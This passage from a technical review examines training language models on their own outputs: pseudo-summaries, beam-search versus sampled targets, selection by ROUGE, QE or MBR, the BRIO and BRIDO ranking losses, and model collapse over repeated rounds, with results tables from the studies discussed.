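Greedy decoding had produced only one summary per article, so selecting by the generator's own ratings could only change which articles the new model learned from. The success of those ratings is therefore not evidence of self-correction. Feng and colleagues explain that the larger pool contained articles the generator had not trained on, and that selection changed the mix, probably in favour of examples that are easy to learn. Accuracy did not improve in their experiment on matrix eigenvalues, where the model used its own probabilities to choose between several answers to the same problem.

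Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, as measured by ROUGE, but was not better at judging them. The researchers attribute this to a weaker correlation between its ratings and Llama-2's summaries. They estimated the breakdown point p\* for each selection method, and these estimates correctly predicted Llama-3's poor result. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that writes good summaries will also be good at filtering them.

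The most striking result came from selecting machine-written summaries by their ROUGE score against the human ones. A model trained on the selected summaries, which covered just 12.5% of the articles, beat one trained on all 307,000 human summaries. The machine-written summaries were not necessarily better, because the researchers selected and tested with the same metric, which favours this method. A high score also indicates that a model could predict the human summary from the article, so the filter removes articles whose human summaries contain unsupported or unusual details. The pool also included the 38,000 articles on which the generator had trained, and its summaries of those were probably closer to the human ones. Training on the human summaries of the same selected articles would show how much of the gain came from the choice of articles.

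### Pseudo-summaries of old articles

Much of the other evidence comes from distillation, in which the teacher usually summarises the articles it was trained on. *Attention Temperature Matters in Abstractive Summarization Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes one test with a student the same size as its teacher, which makes it close to self-training. The teacher was BART, a pretrained summariser with 406 million parameters. It summarised its training articles by beam search, and the student started from BART's weights and trained on those summaries, without any human ones.

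The student did worse than the teacher on all three datasets. ROUGE-1 fell from 44.7 to 43.6 on CNN/DailyMail, from 45.5 to 44.6 on XSum and from 55.4 to 54.4 on New York Times articles. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also fell. Noisy self-training on old inputs had gained 0.4 BLEU points in translation, but it added noise and finished by training on human targets.

A small Transformer without pretraining scored 0.7 points higher on CNN/DailyMail and 1.2 points higher on XSum when trained on BART's summaries instead of human ones. Zhang and colleagues saw no such benefit for pretrained students on CNN/DailyMail or the New York Times. Model-written summaries are probably easier to fit, which helps a small model with no pretraining. A pretrained model can already learn from human summaries, so it has less to gain from simpler ones.

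In *Pre-trained Summarization Distillation*, Shleifer and Rush (2020) compared students trained on human summaries, pseudo-summaries or a mixture of both. They made the students by removing most of the decoder layers from two pretrained summarisers, BART and Pegasus, and training the smaller networks further. The table shows how far each student's ROUGE-2 score was from its teacher's.

| Teacher and dataset | Teacher's ROUGE-2 | Human summaries | Teacher's summaries | Both |
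|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 22.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Pegasus, XSum | 24.5 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 21.1 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Pegasus, CNN/DailyMail | 21.4 | −0.1 | −1.4 | – |

Adding pseudo-summaries to the human ones helped on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, training on pseudo-summaries gave worse results than training on human summaries for both teachers, and mixing in human summaries didn't help BART's student.

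Shleifer and Rush suspect that the quality of the pseudo-summaries made the difference. On XSum, Pegasus's summaries scored about four ROUGE-2 points higher than BART's against the human summaries in the training set. Adding Pegasus's summaries to the data for BART's student moved that student from 0.8 points below its teacher to 0.1 above. Adding BART's summaries to the data for Pegasus's student widened the gap between that student and its teacher from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

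The same explanation is less convincing for CNN/DailyMail. BART's ROUGE-2 score was only about one point lower there than on XSum, yet training on its summaries helped on XSum and hurt on CNN/DailyMail. The amount that models copy from the source articles differs much more between the two datasets.

### Copying and the start of the article

Zhang and colleagues measured copying by counting the four-word sequences in a summary that also appear in the article. The teacher and the student summarised different articles, so the table shows each model's figure beside the figure for human summaries of the same articles. The student here has half as many decoder layers as the teacher.

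| Runs of four words copied | Human | Teacher | Human | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 15% | 56% | 17% | 68% |
| New York Times | 25% | 49% | 29% | 50% |
| XSum | 1% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

On CNN/DailyMail, 15% of the runs were copied in the human summaries used to train the teacher, compared with 56% in the teacher's own summaries. The student trained on the teacher's summaries and reached 68%. The rise from teacher to student was much smaller on the other two datasets. Some of the rise may come from the student's smaller decoder or from the different set of articles, so these figures don't show exactly how much a single round of self-training would add.

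The teacher's summaries also concentrated on the beginning of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, the researchers matched each summary sentence with the most similar sentence in the article. The match was in the first 40% of the article for 74% of the teacher's sentences, compared with 64% for human summaries. The teacher's summaries were also about a third longer.

A likely cause is the way the model distributes its attention. A Transformer's attention weights determine how much each word in the article influences the next word of the summary. Zhang and colleagues plotted these weights for one article and found that the model's attention moved through it word by word, as it would in copying, and stayed within the first 200 words. They also cite earlier research finding that summarisers tend to copy when they are confident about the next word and to write new phrases when they are less certain.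 The sharpening caused by beam-search targets could therefore increase copying even if every copied sentence is accurate.

Their remedy is to spread the teacher's attention more evenly while it writes the pseudo-summaries. The model computes attention weights by dividing each score by a temperature and then applying a softmax, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one. For scores of 2 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. The student trains at the normal temperature, because raising it during training made no useful difference.

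The highest of their main settings reduced the share of copied runs on CNN/DailyMail from 56% to 37% in the teacher's summaries and from 68% to 57% in the student's. With this setting, the student of the same size as BART scored 45.1 on ROUGE-1 on this dataset, above both its teacher (44.7) and the student trained on ordinary beam-search summaries (43.6). On the other datasets, some ROUGE scores were above the teacher's and others were below.

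The altered summaries scored slightly lower on ROUGE-1 than the teacher's ordinary ones, at 44.4 against 44.7 on the test set, but the student trained on them was better. A developer who chose pseudo-targets by ROUGE score would therefore have made the wrong choice. Sampling, another way to get more varied summaries, did not help. A smaller student scored 43.7 when trained on sampled summaries, 44.0 with beam search and 44.8 with the higher attention temperature.

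Human judges also preferred the less concentrated version. For 50 articles, they ranked the human summary and the outputs of three students. The student trained at the highest attention temperature received an average rating of 2.7 (higher is better), compared with 2.4 for the human summaries and 2.1 for the student trained on ordinary pseudo-summaries. In English–German translation, a higher attention temperature made almost no difference, with BLEU scores of 27.9 and 27.8. This fits the idea that the method works mainly by reducing copying, since copying is rarely possible in translation.

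### Learning from probabilities instead of whole summaries

Liu and colleagues used a milder form of self-training, which they call self-knowledge distillation. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, but it learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word and never sees a summary that the teacher wrote. The loss is

L = (1 − λ) × L_human + λ × L_teacher

where L_human is the usual cross-entropy on the human summary, L_teacher measures the difference between the two models' probabilities at each word of that summary, and λ sets the balance between them.

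This has the same effect as averaging the human target with the teacher's prediction. Suppose the next word in the human summary is "pupils", and the teacher gives "pupils" a probability of 0.6 and "students" 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the student's target is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 for "pupils" and 0.15 for "students". This trains the student to give some probability to another acceptable word, which a single human summary can't do. The preceding words still come from the human summary, whereas in training on a beam-search summary they would come from the teacher.

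The researchers also added noise by keeping dropout active in the teacher, and by randomly deleting or replacing words and deleting whole sentences in the student's input.

| ROUGE-1 | Teacher | Student | Student with both kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, CNN/DailyMail | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| No pretraining, XSum | 31.0 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| Pretrained, CNN/DailyMail | 43.5 | 43.4 | 43.8 |
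| Pretrained, XSum | 43.7 | 43.8 | 44.1 |

The pretrained model gained almost nothing in ROUGE-1 without noise and less than half a point with it. The model without pretraining improved more, especially on XSum, where the human summaries are noisiest in that they may contain facts missing from the input. Unlike the beam-search student of Zhang and colleagues, these students still used the human summaries in every training step, which probably explains why they did not fall behind their teachers.

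Human judges compared the pretrained teacher with its noisy student on 20 articles from each dataset. They rated the student more informative 60% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 64% on XSum, a much clearer difference than in the ROUGE scores. They also found it less repetitive but slightly less fluent. Liu and colleagues thought its summaries read like telegrams, and that judges marked them down for this even when they were grammatical. On a set of Wikipedia summaries, judges preferred the student for films and animals but chose the teacher 62% of the time for companies, where the student packed too many names into one sentence.

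### Effects on factual accuracy

None of these studies reports whether a summariser became more or less faithful to its source after training on its own beam-search summaries. He et al. and Feng et al. measured ROUGE, and Palen-Michel and Lignos added other automatic scores that compare a summary with a human-written one. Zhang et al. asked their judges to consider faithfulness, but the overall ranking compared students with each other and with the human summaries, not with the original teacher.

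The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who checked their teachers and noisy students with FactCC. This is a classifier that reads an article and a summary sentence and decides whether they conflict. The share of sentences that it judged consistent rose in all four comparisons:

| Sentences judged consistent | Teacher | Noisy student |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, CNN/DailyMail | 20.8% | 21.4% |
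| No pretraining, XSum | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Pretrained, CNN/DailyMail | 23.7% | 24.8% |
| Pretrained, XSum | 38.7% | 39.9% |

The improvements are statistically significant but only about one point each. The absolute FactCC scores are also hard to believe. Summaries on CNN/DailyMail copy much more from the article than those on XSum, so more of their sentences should be consistent with it, yet FactCC gave them lower scores. The classifier may still be useful for comparing two models on the same dataset, but its scores are weak evidence of how often either model is wrong.

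It is also unclear whether the result would hold for beam-search targets, which are likely to discourage unsupported statements in one way and encourage them in another. More copying should make such statements rarer, since a sentence copied from the article is usually true to it, though it can mislead out of context. On a dataset such as XSum, where copying is rare, the main risk is that the model invents details. Suppose a model has learned from human summaries that reports of accidents begin with the victim's age, and it guesses an age when the article gives none. The human summary at least contained the right age, but the pseudo-summary contains a guess, and training on it reinforces the guessing. The automatic score would hardly change, as with a dropped negation in translation.

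## Selecting among the model's own outputs

Beam search produces several candidate outputs, then discards all but the most probable. The discarded candidates usually include a better one. For example, a summariser's most probable summary may include an invented age for a victim, while its fifth most probable leaves the age out. A developer could train on the better candidate if there were a way to recognise it. The model's own probabilities are a poor guide, and most methods that succeed use outside information, such as a correct answer, a human-written reference or a metric trained on human ratings.

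### A task with checkable answers

Feng and colleagues measured this on a mathematical task for which software can check every answer. A small Transformer takes the 25 entries of a symmetric 5 × 5 matrix and predicts its five eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. An answer counts as correct if the sum of its five errors, divided by the total size of the true eigenvalues, is below a chosen tolerance. If the true eigenvalues have a total size of 50, a tolerance of 1% allows a total error of up to 0.5.

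The model was trained on about 200,000 matrices paired with their correct eigenvalues, then tested on new matrices using different beam widths. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer was correct and how often at least one candidate was.

| Beam width | Top-ranked, 2% tolerance | Best candidate, 2% tolerance | Top-ranked, 1% tolerance | Best candidate, 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
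| 1 (greedy) | 66.9% | 66.9% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 79.3% | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 66.2% | 83.7% | 19.5% | 43.1% |
| 50 | 65.9% | 90.4% | 19.2% | 60.4% |

At 1% tolerance, a beam of 50 contained a correct answer three times as often as greedy decoding produced one. But the beam's top-ranked answer was correct only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than the greedy answer, even though the wider search found answers with higher probability under the model. This is probably because many candidates differ only in their last digits, which are more or less random. Some of the best candidates would then be correct by chance, but they are still as useful for training as any other correct answer.

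The researchers next built training sets of a million examples from the model's answers and trained randomly initialized models on them. The table gives the best of five runs for each set.

| Training targets | Correct at 2% tolerance | Correct at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answers, unchecked | 60.5% | 14.5% |
| Greedy answers correct to within 2% | 72.1% | 20.2% |
| Best of 5 candidates | 69.1% | 19.0% |
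| Best of 10 candidates | 73.9% | 22.7% |
| Best of 50 candidates | 84.0% | 33.4% |
| For comparison: the generator | 66.9% | 20.2% |

The model trained on unchecked answers did worse than the generator, even though it had five times as many examples. With selection, the trained model did better than the generator at 2% tolerance, and larger beams gave better results.

The checker's strictness also mattered. A filter that accepts errors of up to 2% lets many slightly wrong answers through, and the model trained on them was no better than the generator when scored at 1% tolerance. With 12 million examples, tightening the filter from 2% to 1% raised accuracy from 80.1% to 95.1% when scored at 2% tolerance, and from 26.3% to 50.1% at 1%. This fits the breakdown-point formula, in which a checker is better the fewer wrong outputs it accepts for each correct one. The stricter filter also discards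 more, so the generator has to answer about five matrices for every example kept, compared with 1.5 for the looser filter. Developers can generate as many random matrices as they need, but they could run out of news articles.

Selection needs little outside information. Choosing one of 50 candidates supplies at most log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits, while writing out five three-digit numbers takes about 50 bits. However, the checker in this experiment compares each candidate with the correct eigenvalues, so a developer could have trained on those directly. The result is useful mainly for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

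### Starting from the generator or from another model

These models all started from random parameters, but self-training often starts from the generator itself. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues report fine-tuning four existing models on the same sets of a million examples. The table shows the fine-tuned models' accuracy at 2% tolerance.

| Starting point | Before | Unchecked greedy answers | Greedy answers correct to within 2% | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
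|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator | 66% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 67.5% | 74.1% |
| Another model of similar accuracy | 62% | 62.1% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 82.6% |
| A stronger model | 93% | 75.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| A barely trained model | 4% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Random parameters | – | 60.5% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 84.0% |

The appendix labels the last two kinds of data "Beam 10" and "Beam 50". These labels must refer to the candidate the checker judged best, because the scores for random parameters are identical to those in the main experiment. The labels alone could also mean the top-ranked output of a beam that wide. "Beam 1" is the unchecked greedy answer.

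Fine-tuning the generator on its own unchecked answers lowered its accuracy from about 66% to 61.6%, which Feng and colleagues call a clear case of model collapse. Wrong answers can't be the main cause, because the generator did almost as badly when the answers were filtered so that every target was correct to within 2%. Training on the same filtered answers raised the other model of similar accuracy from 62% to 72.9%. The generator learns nothing new from a greedy answer, even one a checker has approved, because it would give that answer anyway. It improved only when the training set included answers it had ranked lower and the beam was wide enough. It is unclear why its accuracy fell by about four points instead of staying the same.

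The stronger model lost accuracy on every set. Even training on the best-of-50 answers, about 90% of which were correct at this tolerance, lowered its accuracy from 93% to 87.3%. Data that improves a weak model can therefore damage a strong one, and a developer who keeps using the same filter as the model improves may eventually make it worse.

### How much better the best candidate summary is

For summaries, researchers usually define the best candidate as the one with the highest ROUGE score against the human summary. Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking*, used beam search to generate 20 candidates per article with Pegasus before it had been trained on any human summaries. Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, made a similar comparison for models fine-tuned on human summaries, using diverse beam search, which penalises candidates for resembling one another.

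| ROUGE-1 | Usual output | Random candidate | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus without fine-tuning, CNN/DailyMail | 35.5 | 34.9 | 26.6 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned BART, CNN/DailyMail | 44.4 | 44.0 | 33.2 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuned Pegasus, XSum | 47.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 52.5 |

The best candidate scored 5 to 10 points higher than the usual output, while a randomly chosen candidate scored only about half a point lower. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether the model assigns higher probability to better summaries, by comparing the best and worst of BART's candidates for each article. BART gave the better summary a higher probability 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

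Part of the gap is due to chance. If 20 candidates were equally good but their ROUGE scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of four points, the highest would score about 7.5 points above the average. In the first row of the table, the best candidate scores 7.7 points above a random one. Some candidates probably score highest only because they happen to use the same words as one human summary, and others would have scored highest against a different human summary of the same article.

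Liu and Liu tried to close the gap by training a separate model to compare an article with its candidate summaries and pick the one likely to score highest. This raised ROUGE-1 to 46.7 on CNN/DailyMail and 47.6 on XSum. The increase was less than a quarter of the available gain on CNN/DailyMail and about a tenth on XSum, even though the model learned from human summaries.

### Choosing the candidate closest to the human target

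For training inputs, a developer can use the human target to choose among the candidates. Kim and Rush did this in translation, where the main benefit was that greedy decoding caught up with beam search. To, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Better Language Models of Code through Self-Improvement*, applied the same idea to models that describe or write computer programs. Their method has four steps:

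1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the human-written targets.
2. Run beam search on every training input and keep all the candidates.
3. Select the candidate with the highest BLEU score against the human target.
4. Fine-tune the model further on the selected candidates.

The table shows three models' BLEU scores on code summarisation (describing in plain English what a piece of code does), averaged over six programming languages.

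| Model | Greedy, before | Beam of ten, before | Greedy, after | Beam of ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 17.3 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| CodeT5 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| UniXcoder | 18.7 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 |

To and colleagues report an average gain of 0.76 points, but the overall scores in their results give a gain of 0.44. The gain was 0.65 with greedy decoding and about a third of a point with beam search. As in Kim and Rush's experiment, greedy decoding after the extra training performed about as well as beam search with a beam size of ten before it.

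For code generation, the models wrote Java methods from descriptions. BLEU rose by 0.8 points on average. CodeT5 with a beam of ten gained by far the most, going from 39.6 to 41.9. The share of programs that exactly matched the human version rose by between 0.25 and 1.3 percentage points, or 5 to 26 of the 2,000 test examples.

To and colleagues also looked for a way to predict when the method works. For each model and programming language in the summarisation task, they compared how much a beam of ten outperformed greedy decoding before the extra training with how much greedy decoding improved afterwards. The correlation was 0.77, which supports the view that the model mostly learns to produce what it could previously find only by searching. But both differences are calculated by subtracting the original greedy score. If that score is too low by chance in one test, both differences will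 be too high, which would produce some correlation even if the method had nothing to do with beam search.

The paper reports no comparison with a model trained on unselected beam outputs, or with one given the same amount of further training on the human targets. The gains therefore can't be credited to selection alone. They also aren't evidence that the models corrected themselves, because the human target determined which candidate was kept.

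### Choosing by agreement

New inputs have no human targets, so the developer needs another criterion. One option is minimum Bayes risk, or MBR, which chooses the candidate that is most similar on average to all the others. In symbols, if H is the set of candidates and u(h, y) measures how similar h is to y, the rule picks the h with the highest value of

(1/|H|) × Σ u(h, y), summed over all y in H

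Each candidate in turn stands in for the missing human translation. In the following example, a model has produced four translations of one sentence. The similarity between two translations is the share of words they have in common, measured as the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | To B | To C | To D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The contract was not signed | – | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
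| B: The contract wasn't signed | 0.67 | – | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| C: The agreement was not signed | 0.80 | 0.44 | – | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| D: The contract was signed | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | – | 0.77 |

MBR picks A, and would do so even if the model gave D the highest probability, because the model's probability for the correct meaning is divided among three wordings. But D comes a close second despite saying the opposite, since a missing "not" barely changes word overlap. A measure that compared meanings would put D last. If three of the four candidates had dropped the negation, any measure of agreement would probably have chosen one of those.

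In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Google researchers trained translation models on outputs chosen this way. They measured similarity with BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations. They also tried quality estimation (QE), in which another neural metric rates each candidate separately against the source sentence. They sampled 256 candidates per sentence from the model, excluding improbable tokens. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on its top-ranked outputs from a beam of four. The scores below come from COMET, a metric they had not used to choose outputs.

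| Fine-tuning targets | English–German | German–English | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.8 | 51.8 | 47.0 |
| Top-ranked beam outputs | 57.1 | 51.8 | 47.0 |
| Chosen by MBR | 58.0 | 53.3 | – |
| Chosen by QE | 59.6 | 55.1 | 51.4 |
| Human translations | 61.0 | 54.2 | 51.0 |

Training on beam outputs lowered the score for English–German and did not raise it for the other two pairs. The Japanese score is unchanged because the researchers kept whichever version of the model did best on a development set, and that was the one from before this training. Training on QE-selected outputs improved all three models, two of them slightly more than training on human translations of the same sentences did. For English–German, 30,000 QE-selected outputs improved the model about as much as 5,000 human translations.

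Fine-tuning on human translations and then on selected outputs also worked. The English–German model scored 61.0 after fine-tuning on human translations. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own outputs for 200,000 new English sentences. Beam outputs lowered the score to 60.1, while QE selection raised it to 61.1 and MBR to 61.5. Neither increase was statistically significant, but professional translators who marked errors in the outputs also found an improvement with QE selection. Their weighted error score was 1.42 for the original model, 1.18 after human translations and 1.10 after QE-selected outputs were added. They did not assess a model trained on beam outputs. In English–Japanese, which had only 1,000 human-translated sentences, adding QE-selected outputs raised the COMET score from 51.0 to 56.7.

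The selected outputs differ from the beam-search outputs in two ways, because they were sampled as well as selected. Training a model on randomly chosen samples would have shown how much of the gain came from selection. In English–German pseudo-training, He and colleagues found samples slightly worse than beam outputs as training targets, so selection probably produced most of the gain.

Separate metrics, BLEURT and the QE metric, scored the translation models' outputs. Both were trained on human ratings, and fine-tuning transfers some of that information to the translation model. QE selection relies on it entirely, while MBR also depends on the quality of the candidates. This may be why QE did better in most comparisons where the model was trained on its own outputs, while MBR did better when a much stronger language model, PaLM 2, supplied the candidates. The researchers suggest that the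 smaller model's samples were too unlike good translations to serve as references for one another.

Choosing outputs by a metric introduced a large bias here. When the researchers used MBR to choose the original model's final translations, BLEURT rose by 4.3 points and COMET by 1.6. Fine-tuning on human translations raised BLEURT by only 0.7 points but COMET by 3.2. A developer looking only at BLEURT would have concluded that MBR selection was much better than fine-tuning on human translations.

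MBR takes a lot of computation because the metric compares every pair of candidates, or about 65,000 pairs for 256 candidates. Scoring one sentence took more than seven minutes on a specialised chip. QE scoring was about 100 times faster, and training on the best of 32 candidates worked as well as training on the best of 256.

### Choosing by resemblance to the source

In summarisation, candidates can be judged partly against the article itself. Ravaut and colleagues scored each candidate summary on eight features, including word overlap with the article, similarity of meaning, length and lack of repetition. To set the weights without human summaries, they used sentences from the article as a substitute target, and the first three worked best for news. Selecting summaries this way raised Pegasus's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail from 35.5 to 36.9. Three human judges also compared the selected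 summary with the model's top-ranked one on 50 articles. For informativeness, they preferred the selected summary on an average of 21 articles and the top-ranked one on 11. For factual consistency, the averages were 19 and 15, and the rest were ties in both comparisons.

The researchers then trained Pegasus on selected summaries of 50,000 articles, after another model had paraphrased a quarter of the summaries to reduce copying. The new model scored 36.7 without selection at test time. After two more rounds it scored 38.5, or 39.8 if the same scoring method also chose its final output. On three other datasets, one round raised scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

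These results use no human summaries, but they rely on the knowledge that journalists put the main facts first. Copying the first three sentences of each CNN/DailyMail article scores 40.4, more than the model achieved after three rounds. The main results also don't include a model trained on top-ranked summaries, so they don't separate the effect of selection from that of paraphrasing or additional training.

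The same scoring method lowered ChatGPT's ROUGE-1 on XSum from 30.5 to 28.0. Human summaries on XSum share few phrases with their articles, so selecting candidates for overlap with the article favors the wrong ones. Pegasus improved on the same dataset, but only because its original summaries were so poor (a score of 18.8) that even a crude criterion was enough to find better ones.

### Learning from the whole ranking

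Fine-tuning on one selected candidate ignores information the others could provide. A model may need to learn both that the summary it considers most probable is bad and that another is good. BRIO, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains the model to assign higher probabilities to better candidates.

The researchers generate a set of candidates by diverse beam search and sort them by ROUGE against the human summary, so that S₁ is the best. Let f(S) be the log-probability the model gives to a summary, adjusted for length. The ranking loss is

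L_rank = Σ max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + (j − i) × λ), summed over all pairs in which S_i ranks above S_j

The constant λ sets how far apart the scores of neighbouring candidates should be. Suppose λ is 0.1 and two neighbouring candidates have f = −1.2 for the better one and f = −1.0 for the worse. The loss for this pair is −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and training reduces it by raising the better summary's probability and lowering the other's. Once the better summary's score is higher by at least 0.1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. BRIO adds this loss to the usual cross-entropy on the human summary so that the model can still write fluent text one word at a time.

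ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 47.8 on CNN/DailyMail, from 47.5 to 49.1 on XSum and from 55.8 to 57.8 on New York Times articles. Generating new candidates with the improved model and training again added only 0.2 points on CNN/DailyMail. Training on just 100 articles raised the CNN/DailyMail score by 1.5 points, which suggests that the model was learning to use its existing abilities better.

The effect on beam search supports this explanation. With the original BART, widening the beam from 4 to 100 lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.3 to 42.8, because the search found summaries that were more probable but worse. After ranking training, the same change raised ROUGE-1 from 47.8 to 48.2. Probability had become a better guide to summary quality, but still a weak one. Its rank correlation with ROUGE, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when measured on each model's own candidates.

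BRIO also removed an error that BART had learned from ordinary training. Some of the human summaries in CNN/DailyMail contain the words "click here", left over from links on the original web page. BART wrote the phrase in 96 of its 11,490 test summaries, and the BRIO model never did. Liu and colleagues think candidates with the phrase rarely got high ROUGE scores, so training made them less probable. The model also copied less, as the share of word pairs that did not appear in the article rose from 9% to 24%, compared with 49% in human summaries.

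However, when the ranking is based on human summaries, the model also learns their faults. Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, checked whether BRIO's summaries were consistent with their articles. They used QAFactEval, which turns a summary into questions and tests whether the article gives the same answers, and G-Eval, in which a large language model rates consistency. They then trained their own model, BRIDO, with the same ranking loss, but ranked candidates mainly by their average ROUGE score against one another, much as MBR does. The human summary can be included as one more text to compare against.

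| Model | ROUGE-1 | QAFactEval (F1) | G-Eval consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN/DailyMail* | | | |
| BART | 44.2 | 80.6 | 4.42 |
| BRIO | 47.7 | 65.9 | 4.45 |
| BRIDO | 45.8 | 75.5 | 4.55 |
| Human summaries | – | 48.6 | 4.43 |
| *XSum* | | | |
| Pegasus | 47.2 | 20.3 | 3.62 |
| BRIO | 48.9 | 19.0 | 3.68 |
| BRIDO | 47.7 | 20.4 | 3.80 |
| Human summaries | – | 15.1 | 3.70 |

The human summaries had the lowest QAFactEval scores, because many contain details that the article doesn't. BRIO moved the models towards those summaries, which raised ROUGE and lowered QAFactEval. BRIDO lost some of the ROUGE gain but recovered most of the QAFactEval loss on CNN/DailyMail and all of it on XSum. G-Eval, however, rates BRIO slightly above the original models. Some of the difference may come from copying, since a test that compares a summary with its article is likely to give higher scores to copied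 phrases, and BRIO copies fewer of them. BRIDO scores higher than BRIO on both QAFactEval and G-Eval.

Lee and colleagues expect agreement to work because there is usually one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so invented details should differ from candidate to candidate. If an article doesn't give a victim's age and the candidates include six different ages, each invented age makes its summary less similar to the rest. If every candidate includes the same invented age, no ranking of them can make that age less likely.

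## Repeated rounds of training on model outputs

An error that gets past selection, such as an invented age, can recur in every later round. Simulations of such feedback loops usually end with less varied text, less accurate models or both. Beam search did more damage than sampling in both studies that compared them. Including human-written text in each round's training data generally limited the damage.

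The simulations handle human-written data in three ways:

- With replacement, each model trains only on the outputs of the previous one.
- With retention, every round also includes some or all of the original human text.
- With accumulation, each round's outputs join the data from all earlier rounds. The human text stays, but its share shrinks unless the researchers add more.

### Beam search in a growing dataset

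Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences from the web given the first half of each. The training set began with 20,000 human-written completions, and each round added 4,000 written by the model and 1,000 written by people. After 13 rounds, the model had written 52,000 of the 85,000 examples, or 61%. Each round started from the original pretrained GPT-2, so errors could pass to the next round only through the text.

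One version of the loop used beam search with a width of ten. The other used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 90%. The researchers measured toxicity with a classifier. They also counted quotation marks, because repetitive outputs tended to be full of them.

| Measure | Nucleus sampling, first model | After 13 rounds | Beam search, first model | After 13 rounds |
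|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per output | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic outputs | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |

With beam search, repetition grew faster than the stability theorem predicts. Under the theorem's more precise version, an initial bias in this dataset can at most roughly double in 13 rounds, so the number of quotation marks should have stayed below 5 even if the human text contained none. Taori and Hashimoto attribute the faster growth to the fact that beam search isn't guaranteed to be calibrated.

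Toxicity fell, which most developers would welcome. In the human text, 23% of completions were toxic. The first model already produced toxic completions less often than that, and beam search widened the gap. The growing dataset partly offset this because later models learned the human rate more accurately.

Taori and Hashimoto reduced the repetition by deliberately overfitting the model. They relied on earlier research showing that a classifier that has memorised its training labels tends to reproduce the proportions of those labels on new inputs, even though it always outputs its top choice. For example, it may give a new photograph of a healthcare worker the label of the most similar training photograph. If two-thirds of the healthcare workers in the training set are labelled "nurse", about two-thirds of those in new photographs will be too.

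When GPT-2 was trained for five times as many epochs, or passes through the data, the final beam-search model wrote 0.8 quotation marks per output instead of 5.7. Much of this improvement came before any feedback, since the first overfitted model wrote only about 0.6. However, perplexity on test text rose from 32 to 599, so the typical probability of each correct token fell from about 3% to 0.2%. A quarter of the five-word sequences in the first overfitted model's outputs also appeared in its training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling kept repetition slightly lower without these drawbacks, so it seems the better remedy when developers can choose the decoding method.

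### Replacing the human text

The best-known simulation also used beam search. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block with a beam width of five. They then trained the next model on these predictions.

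The first model had a perplexity of 34 on human text. When later rounds included no human text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, the models became only slightly worse. However, the models were trained for five epochs without human text and ten with it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the original data.

The text degraded visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about churches, but with muddled dates. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity. Over the rounds, the models produced more text that was very likely under the first model, and also some text that the first model would never have produced.

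Whether this counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Shumailov and colleagues define it as models first losing rare events and later converging to a distribution with little resemblance to the original. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. These include any increase in error, an unlimited increase in error, a loss of variety and the appearance of invented content. They note that in an earlier version of the OPT experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above its starting point. They argue that this counts as collapse only under the definition based on invented content.

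Schaeffer et al. also consider replacement unrealistic for companies that train models on web data, since they have no reason to delete the human text they already have. This objection is weaker for self-training, where a developer may choose to train only on pseudo-targets, as Halder et al. and Bathla et al. did in their translation experiments.

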